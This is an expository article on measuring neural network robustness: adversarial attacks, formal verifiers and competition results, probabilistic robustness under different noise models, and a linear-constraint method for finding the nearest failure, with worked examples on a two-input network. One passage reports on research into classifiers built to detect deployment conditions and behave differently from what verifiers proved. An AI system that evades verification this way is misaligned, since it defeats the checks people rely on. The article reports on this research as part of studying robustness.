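# Measuring neural network robustness with constraints and probability estimates

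## What a robustness measurement can and cannot guarantee

The robustness of a neural network is the degree to which its answers stay correct when its inputs change slightly. The best-known failures are in image classifiers, which can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by less than a person would notice. Robustness can be measured by the distance from an input to the nearest one the network gets wrong, or by how often the network makes mistakes on nearby inputs.

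### Scores, margins and perturbations

A classifier takes a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel in each colour), computes a score for each label, and outputs the label with the highest score. It computes the scores through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with 0. The unit is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative.

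The margin m(x) of an input x is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The network is right when m(x) > 0 and fails when m(x) ≤ 0, so a tie counts as a failure. Some papers use the opposite sign. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) uses a "property function" s = −m, so failures occur where s ≥ 0.

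A perturbation is a change to the input, and a robustness measurement covers only perturbations up to some radius r. The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its length. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. If one coordinate moves by 0.3 and another by −0.4, the perturbation has L∞ length 0.4 and L2 length 0.5. With two inputs, the points within radius r form a square under L∞ and a disc under L2. The choice of norm matters much more with many inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and if each shifts by 2/255 (two steps on the usual brightness scale), the L∞ length is about 0.008 while the L2 length is about 0.43.

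An adversarial example is a perturbed input, within the radius, that makes the network fail although it classified the original correctly.

### Attacks, proofs and samples

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether a network fails anywhere within radius r of a given input. Adversarial testing gives upper bounds on robustness, formal verification gives lower bounds, and statistical verification gives probabilities. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai et al., 2024) sorts many of the existing methods in much the same way.

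An attack searches for a failure. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, moving the point back inside the radius if a step goes too far. If it reaches an input with m ≤ 0, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that input and seeing the wrong label. The size of the perturbation is then only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure, because the search may have missed a closer one.

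If a search for failures finds none, very little follows about whether the network is robust. An annual contest for verification programs illustrates this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report its latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One deliberately minimal entrant, SuperSimple, looks for failures with PGD alone. On 200 questions about CIFAR-100 image classifiers, it found 33 failures, as many as the winning program, α,β-CROWN, so PGD is a good attack on ordinary questions. But the contest also includes SoundnessBench, a set of 60 questions whose designers deliberately hid some failures where PGD has trouble finding them. SuperSimple found none of these failures, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

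A proof establishes that m(x) > 0 for every x within the radius, including untested points, so it gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest failure. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If a proof covers radius 0.1 and an attack succeeds at 0.4, the nearest failure is more than 0.1 and at most 0.4 away. A proof for a larger radius or a successful attack at a smaller distance would narrow that range.

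To estimate the violation probability p by sampling, the user picks an input model, meaning a probability distribution over perturbed inputs, draws many inputs from it and computes the fraction that fail. A single failing draw proves that a failure exists and is itself a successful attack. A run without failures shows only that p is probably small. A million random draws would almost certainly miss a set of failures that fills a billionth of the space within the radius, even though an attacker needs only one point in that set.

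SobolBox, an entrant in the contest, samples the network and then optimizes from the most promising samples. It returns "holds" when the range of outputs it has seen excludes a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On a benchmark of 21 questions about image-generating networks, α,β-CROWN found 12 failures, while SobolBox found 10 and received penalties for two wrong answers.

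Webb and colleagues gave two reasons for sampling instead of relying on proof. The first, which still holds, is that proof gives only a yes or a no, and a "no" is the same whether failures are everywhere or confined to a tiny region of the input space. The second is that proof required too much computation. They wrote in 2019 that exact methods did not scale to common image classifiers with hundreds of inputs, but that objection now needs considerable updating.

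### Why exact proof is hard

The ReLUs make verification difficult. Without activation functions, a network is a single affine map (a linear function plus a constant), and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the usual verification questions about it reduce to linear programs, which computers solve efficiently.

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, and it is linear once its state is fixed. The obvious method is therefore to solve one linear problem for every combination of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ such problems. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, were tiny by modern standards, but each had 300 ReLUs and therefore up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

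Cleverer methods avoid most of these cases most of the time, but probably no method always avoids them. Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed failure can be checked quickly by running the network once, but no known method can always decide whether a failure exists in time polynomial in the size of the network, and few computer scientists expect one. The opposite question, whether every input meets the specification, is coNP-complete, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that this holds even for narrow networks, which have few units per layer. A failing input is itself a short proof of failure, but nobody knows how to produce a comparably short proof of robustness in every case.

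Networks with few inputs are easier to verify, but running time grows quickly with the number of inputs. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), brute-force enumeration is essentially optimal in how its running time scales with input dimension.

These statements all concern the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs and only occasionally had to split one into its two cases.

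### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Given unlimited time, a complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample. The strongest ones now combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer, computing linear lower and upper bounds on each unit that hold for every allowed input. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive, the proof is complete. If the bounds are too loose to decide, branch and bound picks a ReLU, splits the problem into the cases where it is active and inactive, and computes tighter bounds for each. Graphics processors handle many of these cases in parallel.

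The ACAS Xu networks are a good measure of progress. Before Reluplex, dedicated tools handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The early ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on that benchmark and four harder ones, as Ladner and colleagues report them. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

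| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, fully connected | 13 thousand | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68–76 thousand | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

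So exact methods are no longer limited to toy networks, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The perfect score on VGGNet-16 covers only 18 questions, which range from changes to a single pixel up to changes to all of them, and a network is much easier to verify when almost all of its input stays fixed. The transformers are nearly two thousand times smaller but were much harder to verify, partly because attention involves more difficult functions than ReLU. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks also exclude questions that a basic bounding method could already answer, so their percentages are not shares of typical inputs.

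Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, obtained unfiltered figures in an experiment. He trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make them provably robust, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs hit the limit, and for the worst network 14% did. That network classified 85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 60% of them at an L∞ radius of 2/255. For a similar network at 8/255, the figures were 58% and 35%. These are decent results for proofs, but the radii are small and the networks are not very accurate.

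A verifier's answer of "holds" is also reliable only if the program is correct. The organizers can check a reported failure by running the network on it, but they have no such test for a reported proof. They accept a proof unless another program produces a valid counterexample, though requiring checkable proofs is one of their long-term goals. On the transformer benchmark, a program called ACT, which placed tenth of thirteen in the regular track, returned "holds" for all 200 questions and got full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be very good at transformers, but the designers had removed nearly every question with a findable failure, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal an unsound verifier. ACT had ten answers marked incorrect on other benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well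 as false proofs.

Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use. Verifiers analyze a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step, in ways that depend on the hardware and the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect these details and behave differently in deployment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They designed those networks to mislead, so the result does not suggest that an ordinary network will behave very differently from what was proved. The result matters most when the network comes from an untrusted source, or when a proved margin is so thin that rounding could erase it.

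### A network small enough to draw

For the methods in the coming sections it helps to have one network on which every answer can be checked by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLUs, and its margin is

m(x) = ReLU(x₂ + 4) − 1 − 6·ReLU(x₁ − 1).

On one reading, the correct label scores ReLU(x₂ + 4) and the only other label scores 1 + 6·ReLU(x₁ − 1). Every measurement starts from (0, 0), where the correct label scores 4 and the other scores 1, so m = 3 and the network classifies this point correctly.

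With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the failure region is everything on or below a boundary with one bend. The boundary is flat at x₂ = −3 up to x₁ = 1, then rises six units for every unit to the right. The point (0, 0) lies above the flat part and to the left of the sloped part, so it is outside the failure region.

At (0, 0), the ReLU that contains x₂ is active and the one that contains x₁ is inactive. A small step up or down therefore changes the margin, but a small step left or right does not. Testing the network only near the starting point would not reveal the slope farther out in the x₁ direction.

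## Choosing the quantity and the distribution of perturbations

The distance to the nearest failure matters most to a user worried about an attacker, and the frequency of failures to one worried about a noisy camera.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, separate three questions about any robustness requirement. Does it hold? If not, how easily can an attacker find a violation? And how often does an ordinary user meet one? They give each question its own score, averaged over a dataset:

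- Constraint satisfaction is the share of inputs for which every point within the radius meets the requirement.
- Constraint security is the share of inputs for which a chosen attack (PGD, in their experiments) finds no violation.
- Constraint accuracy is the share of random nearby points that meet the requirement, with the points drawn uniformly from within the radius.

If an input meets the requirement everywhere within the radius, no attack or random draw can find a violation there. Constraint satisfaction therefore never exceeds the other two scores, but it can be far below them. Casadio and colleagues tested a requirement that limits how far the network's output may move. Its constraint accuracy under random sampling was 100%, but on their ordinarily trained network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the verifier Marabou gave a constraint satisfaction of only 0.5%.

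They called the sampled scores deceptively high and left them out of the rest of their analysis, which makes sense for a study of attacks. But 100% is a valid answer to the question about ordinary users if ordinary inputs vary in the same way as the random draws. That is a big assumption, and much of this section is about it.

### Distance to the nearest failure

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, start from a distance. Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to x. The pointwise robustness at x is

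ρ(x) = inf { r ≥ 0 : some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r has f(x′) ≠ f(x) },

where "inf" means, roughly, the smallest such r. The definition compares x′ with the network's own label for x, not with the correct label. So a network that mislabels a photograph, and everything near it, scores well on that photograph. It is safer to compute ρ only for inputs that the network classifies correctly, where it equals the distance to the nearest failure.

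Two statistics then summarize ρ over inputs drawn from the data distribution, given a threshold r:

- adversarial frequency: φ(r) = P( ρ(x) ≤ r )
- adversarial severity: μ(r) = E[ ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ r ]

Frequency is the share of inputs that have a differently labelled point within the threshold distance, and severity is the mean distance from those inputs to the nearest such point. In practice, testers compute both averages over a test set. Bastani and colleagues used a threshold of 20 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, intending that no smaller change would alter how a person classifies the image.

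Suppose five test images have distances of 4, 9, 15, 26 and 40 steps. Three are at most 20, so the frequency is 60%. The severity is the mean of those three distances, (4 + 9 + 15)/3 ≈ 9.3 steps. The name "severity" is a little confusing, because a smaller number means a worse failure.

Severity can also get worse when robustness improves. Suppose retraining raises the third distance from 15 to 21 and changes nothing else. The frequency falls to 40%, as it should. But the mildest of the three failures is no longer in the average, so the severity falls to 6.5, which counts as worse. Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as usually the more important statistic and use severity to distinguish networks with similar frequencies. This example is a good reason to do the same.

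For correctly classified inputs and a given radius, constraint satisfaction is one minus the adversarial frequency. Pointwise robustness also measures the smallest change that could let an attacker succeed, but not how hard that change is to find. Because exact distances take a lot of computation, testers usually substitute the upper bound found by a search, so the resulting adversarial frequency may be lower than the true value but never higher.

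### The probability of failure

Webb and colleagues replaced the distance with a probability. Let X be a random perturbed input, drawn from an input model with density g. The violation probability is

p = P( m(X) ≤ 0 ) = ∫ 1[m(x) ≤ 0] g(x) dx,

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the network fails at x and 0 otherwise. Probabilistic robustness is 1 − p. Definitions differ slightly here too: Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, counts changes from the network's original label instead of departures from the correct one.

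For the example network, the noise is uniform over an L∞ box of radius r around (0, 0), which is the square from −r to r in both coordinates. So p is the area of the failing part of the square divided by 4r². The sloped part of the failure boundary is the line x₂ = 6x₁ − 9, and every point on or below it fails.

- At r = 1.25, the line has climbed only to −1.5 when it reaches the square's right edge. The bottom of the square is at −1.25, so the line misses it and p = 0.
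- At r = 1.5, the line enters through the bottom edge at x₁ = 1.25 and leaves through the right edge at x₂ = 0. The failures fill a triangle 0.25 wide and 1.5 high, with area 3/16. The square has area 9, so p = 1/48, or about 2.1%.
- At r = 2, the line enters through the bottom edge at x₁ = 7/6 and leaves through the top edge at x₁ = 11/6. The failures fill a triangle 2/3 wide and 4 high (area 4/3) and a strip to its right 1/6 wide and 4 high (area 2/3). That is 2 out of 16, so p = 1/8.

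At a radius of 9/7, or about 1.29, the square touches the failure region at one corner. This radius is the L∞ pointwise robustness at (0, 0). The network is not worst-case robust here because a failure exists, yet p = 0 because a single point has no area. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples may occupy a set to which the input model gives probability zero. Worst-case robustness implies p = 0 for every input model within the radius, but the converse is false.

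Distance and probability also respond differently to a larger radius. Adversarial frequency cannot fall as the radius grows, but the violation probability under uniform noise can, although it rose in this example. If all the failures sit in a small pocket near the input, doubling the radius leaves the pocket unchanged and multiplies the sampled volume by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, the pocket's share of that volume becomes negligible. A low p at a large radius therefore does not imply a low p at a smaller one, and a tester interested in a range of radii should measure p at several of them.

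### Quantiles and tolerances

The violation probability treats a near miss and a comfortable success alike. A quantile of the margin keeps that information. For a tolerance η, let

q_η = the largest t such that P( m(X) ≥ t ) ≥ 1 − η.

The network's margin is at least q_η with probability 1 − η. If q_η is positive, then p is at most η. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) bases a training method on the same idea of enforcing correct behaviour for most perturbations instead of all.

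In the square of radius 1.5, the share of points with margin at most t is (t + 1.5)²/108, for t between −1.5 and 1.5. Setting t = 0 gives 1/48 again. With a tolerance of 3%, q_η is 0.3, so the network passes. With a tolerance of 1%, q_η is about −0.46, so it fails. The worst margin in the square is −1.5.

Quantiles are limited too, because they don't measure how bad the outcomes beyond the cutoff are. Zhao lists alternatives that do, such as conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst outcomes. In the same square, the average margin over the worst 3% of draws is −0.3, even though the 3% quantile is +0.3.

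In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) object to tolerances because the choice of η needs a justification and "the probability of misclassification is below a tolerance" is already harder to interpret than "no failure exists". A finite sample cannot establish even the probabilistic claim with certainty, so the tester also needs an error probability α and ends up making a statement about the probability of a probability. The objection to tolerances is fair for pass-or-fail decisions, which need one, but a tester can report an estimate of p without choosing any tolerance. The error probability is harder to avoid because an estimate from a finite sample is uncertain.

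### Random pairs of inputs

Every measure so far starts from a particular input. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a property of the whole network. They point out that the obvious requirement, that any two inputs within distance r of each other receive the same label, is too strong. In fact, if the input space is connected, no classifier that uses more than one label can meet it, because there are always two points within distance r of each other on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

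Their alternative draws two inputs, x and x′, independently from the data distribution and looks at the network's numerical outputs F instead of its labels. The network is probabilistically robust in their sense if

P( ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − η.

For at least a fraction 1 − η of close pairs of inputs, the output changes by at most k times as much as the input. When this bound holds for all pairs, it is called a Lipschitz condition.

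The condition limits how steeply the network's output changes, not whether the network makes errors. If the output is the margin of the example network, its steepest slope is √37 ≈ 6.1 in the L2 norm. With k = 7, every pair therefore satisfies the condition, although the network fails on a large region. With k = 2, pairs on the steep part violate it even when both points are classified correctly. To rule out errors, the condition must be combined with a margin. If m(x) is greater than k·r and the pair satisfies the condition, then x′ cannot fail.

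Two photographs drawn independently from a dataset will almost never be within a small distance of each other, so the dataset contains almost no evidence about the event whose probability is being estimated. The result therefore depends heavily on the tester's assumed model of the data. Mangal and colleagues expect that the true distribution will usually be unknown and suggest using a standard one instead, which they say still gives useful information. That may be so, but the paper contains no experiment showing how much, because they had not yet finished implementing their algorithm.

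### How the noise changes the answer

The input model is usually uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve, and Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Neither has a maximum size, so a tester who uses either must also decide how to handle draws outside the radius.

The choice of distribution matters a great deal, even with two inputs. Uniform noise in the box of radius 1.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.87 in each coordinate. The table gives the example network's violation probability under that noise and under Gaussian and Laplace noise, with standard deviations starting from the same value.

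| Noise in each coordinate | Keeping every draw | Discarding draws outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Laplace | 4.8% | 0.3% |

If the tester keeps every draw, Laplace noise is the most damaging of the three, because its long tails reach deep into the failure region. If the tester discards the draws outside the box, the order reverses, because the failures inside the box are near its right edge and lower right corner, while the truncated distributions concentrate near the centre. The tester can also move each stray draw to the nearest point of the box, which gives 2.7% for Gaussian noise. A report of "robustness to Gaussian noise" is therefore incomplete without the standard deviation and the treatment of the tails.

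The violation probability also depends on the shape of the allowed region. Uniform noise in an L2 disc of radius 1.5 gives a probability of just under 0.1%, about a twentieth of that for the box, because the disc leaves out the corners and its edge only just crosses the boundary.

When a network has thousands of inputs, almost every perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball has almost exactly the maximum length. In d dimensions, the points within a fraction 1 − δ of the ball's radius fill (1 − δ)ᵈ of its volume. The points within 99% of the radius therefore fill 98% of a disc's area, but only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of a ball in 3,072 dimensions. In practice, "uniform noise up to radius r" is noise of size r. A tester who expects mostly small disturbances should first draw the length from a distribution that reflects that expectation, and then draw a random direction.

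Gaussian noise behaves similarly in high dimensions. With standard deviation σ in each coordinate, its L2 length is nearly always close to σ√d, or about 55σ for 3,072 inputs. If the tester sets σ so that this length matches the radius of the ball, the two kinds of noise are nearly the same and should give similar answers unless failures are extremely rare.

In an L∞ box of radius r, the same concentration means that uniform random draws almost never land near a corner. A draw has an L2 length of about r√(d/3), which is 32r for 3,072 inputs, while a corner is 55r from the centre. An attacker who may change every pixel by r can still choose a corner directly.

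Image transformations need a different input model from pixel noise. To test rotations, the tester chooses a distribution for the angle, such as uniform between −10° and 10°, and the angle then determines every pixel. The rotated copies of an image form a curve in a space of thousands of dimensions, so noise with a density over that space has probability zero of producing any of them. The copies also don't stay close to the original in L∞ distance, because moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixels by the full 255 steps. Even a very small violation probability under pixel noise therefore gives no guarantee about rotation.

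Most of the literature is nevertheless about pixel noise. Of the fifteen entries in Zhao's table of evaluation methods, twelve use noise bounded by a norm, two use transformations such as rotation and translation, and one alters characters in text prompts. Some guarantees are also limited to particular input distributions. *PROVEN* (2018) computes certificates for the violation probability, but they apply only to zero-mean Gaussian noise and independent bounded noise.

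### When the distribution is unknown

Testers are supposed to justify their input model with evidence from the application, but often they have no such evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose taking the worst case over a set of distributions instead. For an input x with correct label y, their measure is

inf over ω in Ω of P( f(x + e) = y ), with the perturbation e drawn from ω,

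where Ω is a set of distributions that produce only perturbations within the radius. One minus this value is the largest violation probability that any distribution in Ω can cause.

When Ω contains a single distribution, the measure is ordinary probabilistic robustness. Wang and colleagues prove that it equals worst-case robustness when Ω contains every distribution within the radius, because Ω then includes one that always produces the same adversarial perturbation.

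For the example network at radius 1.5, uniform noise gives p = 1/48. If the tester instead allows any distribution whose density is nowhere more than c times the uniform density, the most harmful one puts as much probability as it can on the failing triangle. This gives p = c/48, up to a maximum of 1, so p is 21% with c = 10 and 100% with c = 48. The tester now has to choose c instead of a distribution, and p is just as sensitive to that choice.

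For real networks, Wang and colleagues search for a harmful distribution by training one:

1. They freeze the classifier and attach a small network that reads the classifier's internal features for an image and, in some versions, the image's correct label.
2. The small network outputs the settings of a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of 3, 7 or 12 bell-shaped distributions in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions.
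3. They draw a perturbation from the mixture, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, and squash it so that no pixel changes by more than the radius.
4. They train the small network, on training images that the classifier gets right, to make the classifier's margin as low as possible.
5. They draw fresh perturbations for correctly classified test images and count how often the classifier is still right.

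The learned noise is much more harmful than standard noise. For ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 16/255, 97.2% of predictions survived uniform noise, 95.3% survived Gaussian noise and 95.1% survived Laplace noise. Only 76.3% survived the learned noise, and none survived AutoAttack, a strong standard collection of attacks. For all twelve combinations of network and dataset in the main comparison, the survival rate under learned noise was between the rates under attack and under standard noise. Tests with standard noise can therefore considerably overestimate robustness to other noise of the same maximum size.

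The estimate can overstate a model's robustness, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a conservative lower bound. The training procedure searches only Gaussian mixtures and may not find the worst of those. If it stops too early, the estimate is too high, just as it would be with a weak attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that restricting the search to mixtures makes the estimate less conservative than the ideal measure, and the experiments suggest that the difference is large.

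The worst noise that may depend on the image should be at least as harmful as the worst noise that may not, since the first kind includes the second. They prove this for the ideal measure. But in their experiments with ResNet18 and seven mixture components, 84.2% of predictions survived the image-dependent noise and only 73.3% survived the independent noise. Longer training also kept finding more harmful distributions. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, survival under a three-component mixture fell from 39% after 100 passes through the data to 31% after 300 and 25% after 500. The main experiments used 50 passes. The percentages from the subset can't be compared with the main results, but there was no sign that the search had levelled off.

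For the same network, dataset and radius, variations of the method gave survival rates from 36.9% to 85.4%. The lowest rate came from a version that generates noise directly at full resolution. Wang and colleagues reasonably left this version out of the main experiments because it needed a lot of computation and was unstable to train. But if full-resolution noise is allowed, the true minimum survival rate for this network is at most about 37%, roughly half the main reported figure of 76.3%.

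The tester must still choose a norm and a radius, and the method ignores perturbations outside them. Motion blur at the mildest setting left 73.7% of ResNet18's CIFAR-10 predictions correct, below the supposedly conservative value of 76.3%, and the same happened for seven of the twelve ordinarily trained networks. Blur can change pixels by more than 16/255, so these results don't contradict the theory, but they show that the value is not a lower bound on accuracy under everyday disturbances.

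The learned distribution may also be more harmful than realistic noise. In the headline results, the noise depends on both the image and its correct label, and its distribution is trained using the classifier's gradients. Real sensor noise can depend on the image, for example by being stronger in dark areas, but it is not generated from the correct label or optimized to lower the classifier's margin. A tester who knows that the noise is independent of the label, or has measured its typical strength, should restrict Ω accordingly. Without such limits, the measure moves towards worst-case robustness, for which attacks and proofs are better tools.

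## Finding the nearest failure with linear constraints

Computing the pointwise robustness ρ(x) exactly is as hard as verification, because the distance to the nearest failure determines whether a failure exists within any given radius. Bastani and colleagues therefore compute an approximation that is never smaller than the true distance. They describe the network with linear constraints, limit the search to the region around x where the network is linear, and find the nearest differently labelled point there.

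### From a network to a linear program

A linear program minimises a linear quantity subject to linear equalities and inequalities. To turn a network into one, Bastani and colleagues give every unit its own variable. A layer of weighted sums becomes a list of equalities, one per unit. A ReLU with input z and output y becomes an either-or constraint:

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and y = z).

Finally, a set of inequalities requires a chosen target label to score at least as high as every other label. Apart from ties, an input satisfies all these constraints exactly when the network gives it the target label.

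Linear programming can't handle the either-or constraints because it needs the allowed points to form a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The points allowed by a ReLU constraint don't form such a set. They include z = −1 with y = 0, and z = 1 with y = 1, but not the point halfway between them, z = 0 with y = 0.5.

Bastani and colleagues remove the choice. They run the network on the starting input x, record the state of each ReLU, and keep only the alternative that holds there:

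- If the ReLU is inactive at x, require z ≤ 0 and y = 0.
- If the ReLU is active at x, require z ≥ 0 and y = z.

The formula printed in Bastani and colleagues' paper swaps the two outputs; the version above corrects this. The inequalities on z confine the search to the linear region of x. They chose this region because earlier work had traced adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of networks, so they expected to find many failures there.

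What remains is a linear program:

minimise r, subject to −r ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ r for every coordinate i, the equalities of the network, the inequalities of the linear region, and the inequalities of the target label.

The L∞ norm suits this method because linear inequalities can express the requirement that no coordinate changes by more than r. The L2 norm would need a quadratic constraint.

For an image classifier, the program has thousands of inequalities, most of which do not affect the answer, so Bastani and colleagues add them only as needed. The solver finds the best solution using the equalities alone, adds any inequalities that solution violates, and solves again, repeating until none are violated. Leaving out constraints cannot raise the minimum, so when the best solution to the reduced program satisfies every constraint, it is also the best solution to the full program. On their network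 for handwritten digits, this cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

They save more time by considering only one target label, the one with the second-highest score at x. A full search would solve a program for each wrong label and take the smallest distance. The runner-up is a sensible guess, but another label may be nearer. Suppose the original label scores 10, the runner-up 8 and a third label 7. If each step of perturbation can close the gap to the runner-up by 0.5 and the gap to the third label by 1.5, then the runner-up is 4 steps away and the third label is only 2 steps away.

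### How far off the answer can be

At (0, 0) in the example network, only the ReLU that contains x₂ is active. The linear region is therefore x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ −4, and inside it the margin is x₂ + 3. A failure requires x₂ ≤ −3, so the linear program returns a distance of 3, for instance at (0, −3).

With two ReLUs there are only four combinations of states, so an exact search can solve a linear program for each.

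| ReLU with x₁ | ReLU with x₂ | Margin | Distance to nearest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | active | x₂ + 3 | 3 |
| active | active | x₂ + 9 − 6x₁ | 9/7 |
| inactive | inactive | −1 | 4 |
| active | inactive | 5 − 6x₁ | 4 |

The true distance is 9/7, the smallest of the four. The restricted search returns more than twice that distance because the nearest failure lies just across the line x₁ = 1, outside the search region.

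With a threshold of 2, the restricted search would count this input as robust. Yet uniform noise of radius 2 makes the network fail one time in eight, so 20 random draws would have a 93% chance of exposing at least one failure. The linear program can therefore miss failures that are common and easy to find.

The linear region may also contain no point with the target label. The program then has no solution, the estimated distance is infinite, and the input counts as robust at every threshold. A tester should report how often this happens, because it may only mean that the region was small.

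Bastani and colleagues discard one of the two alternatives in the either-or constraint, but verifiers often use a relaxation, which replaces the pair with a convex set that contains both. The relaxation allows some failures that the real network cannot produce, so the distance to the nearest allowed failure is a lower bound on the true distance. This bound is exactly 9/7 on the example network, but it can be looser on real networks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares such bounds with PGD on ten images from MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances at which PGD succeeded. Solving the relaxed programs more thoroughly did not close the gap.

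### The experiments of 2016

Bastani and colleagues tested their method on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, with their usual threshold of 20 brightness steps. They compared it with an earlier attack that uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. That attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that shrinks as the network's output approaches the target label.

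They also fine-tuned the network to make it more robust. In each round they ran one of the two searches on the training images, added the failures it found to the training set with their correct labels, and trained the network a little further. The table gives the results after two rounds.

| Network | Test accuracy | Adversarial frequency by L-BFGS | Adversarial frequency by constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
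| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on constraint examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Neither search can overstate the adversarial frequency, so when they disagree about the same network, the higher figure is closer to the truth. For the original network, the constraint method found an adversarial frequency of 7.15%, over five times the 1.32% that L-BFGS found in about the same time. Bastani and colleagues also tried the signed-gradient attack, which changes every pixel by the full 20 in a single step. It found one failure among the 10,000 test images, a frequency of 0.01%. The true frequency could be higher than all three figures.

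The rows for the fine-tuned networks show that fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples removed few of the failures. By the constraint method, their frequency fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%, a reduction of about 2.5%. A developer with only the L-BFGS attack would have concluded that a quarter of the failures were gone, because the frequency measured with L-BFGS fell from 1.32% to 0.99%. The network had learned to resist the particular failures that L-BFGS finds, and nearly all the others remained. Bastani and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the attack.

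The same suspicion applies to the paper's own method. The fall from 7.15% to 5.03% is a reduction of 30%, but it was measured with the constraint method on a network trained on that method's examples. It is fairer to test each network with the search whose examples it did not train on. On that test, fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples removed 2.5% of the failures, and fine-tuning on constraint examples removed 15% (from 1.32% to 1.12%). The constraint examples still do better, but by a smaller margin than the 30% figure suggests.

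Another difference between the two sets of training examples complicates even this comparison. The nearest failure lies exactly on the decision boundary, and rounding its pixels to whole brightness steps can push it back to the correct side. To prevent this, Bastani and colleagues required the wrong label to score higher by a set margin. They used 3.0 for the constraint method but only 0.15 for L-BFGS, which found far fewer examples at higher settings. The constraint examples therefore lay further inside the failure region, which may have made them more useful for training, regardless of which algorithm found them.

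Robustness was much worse on CIFAR-10. The network-in-network model, a 23-layer classifier with 91.3% test accuracy, had an adversarial frequency of 61.5% and an adversarial severity of 2.82 steps, a change far too small for a person to see. The search took 10 to 15 seconds per image. One round of fine-tuning on constraint examples reduced the frequency only to 59.6%, although the severity improved to 3.88 steps.

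These figures are now out of date, and a tester today would not choose the method as the main attack on a large network. The warning about grading is still relevant. In 2018, researchers broke seven of the defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, by attacking them in ways their designers had not tried.

### Checking attacks against exact distances

An exact solver avoids the grading problem because the distance it returns does not depend on any attack. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used the verifier Reluplex to find out how close a good attack comes to the true distance and whether adversarial training really moves failures further away.

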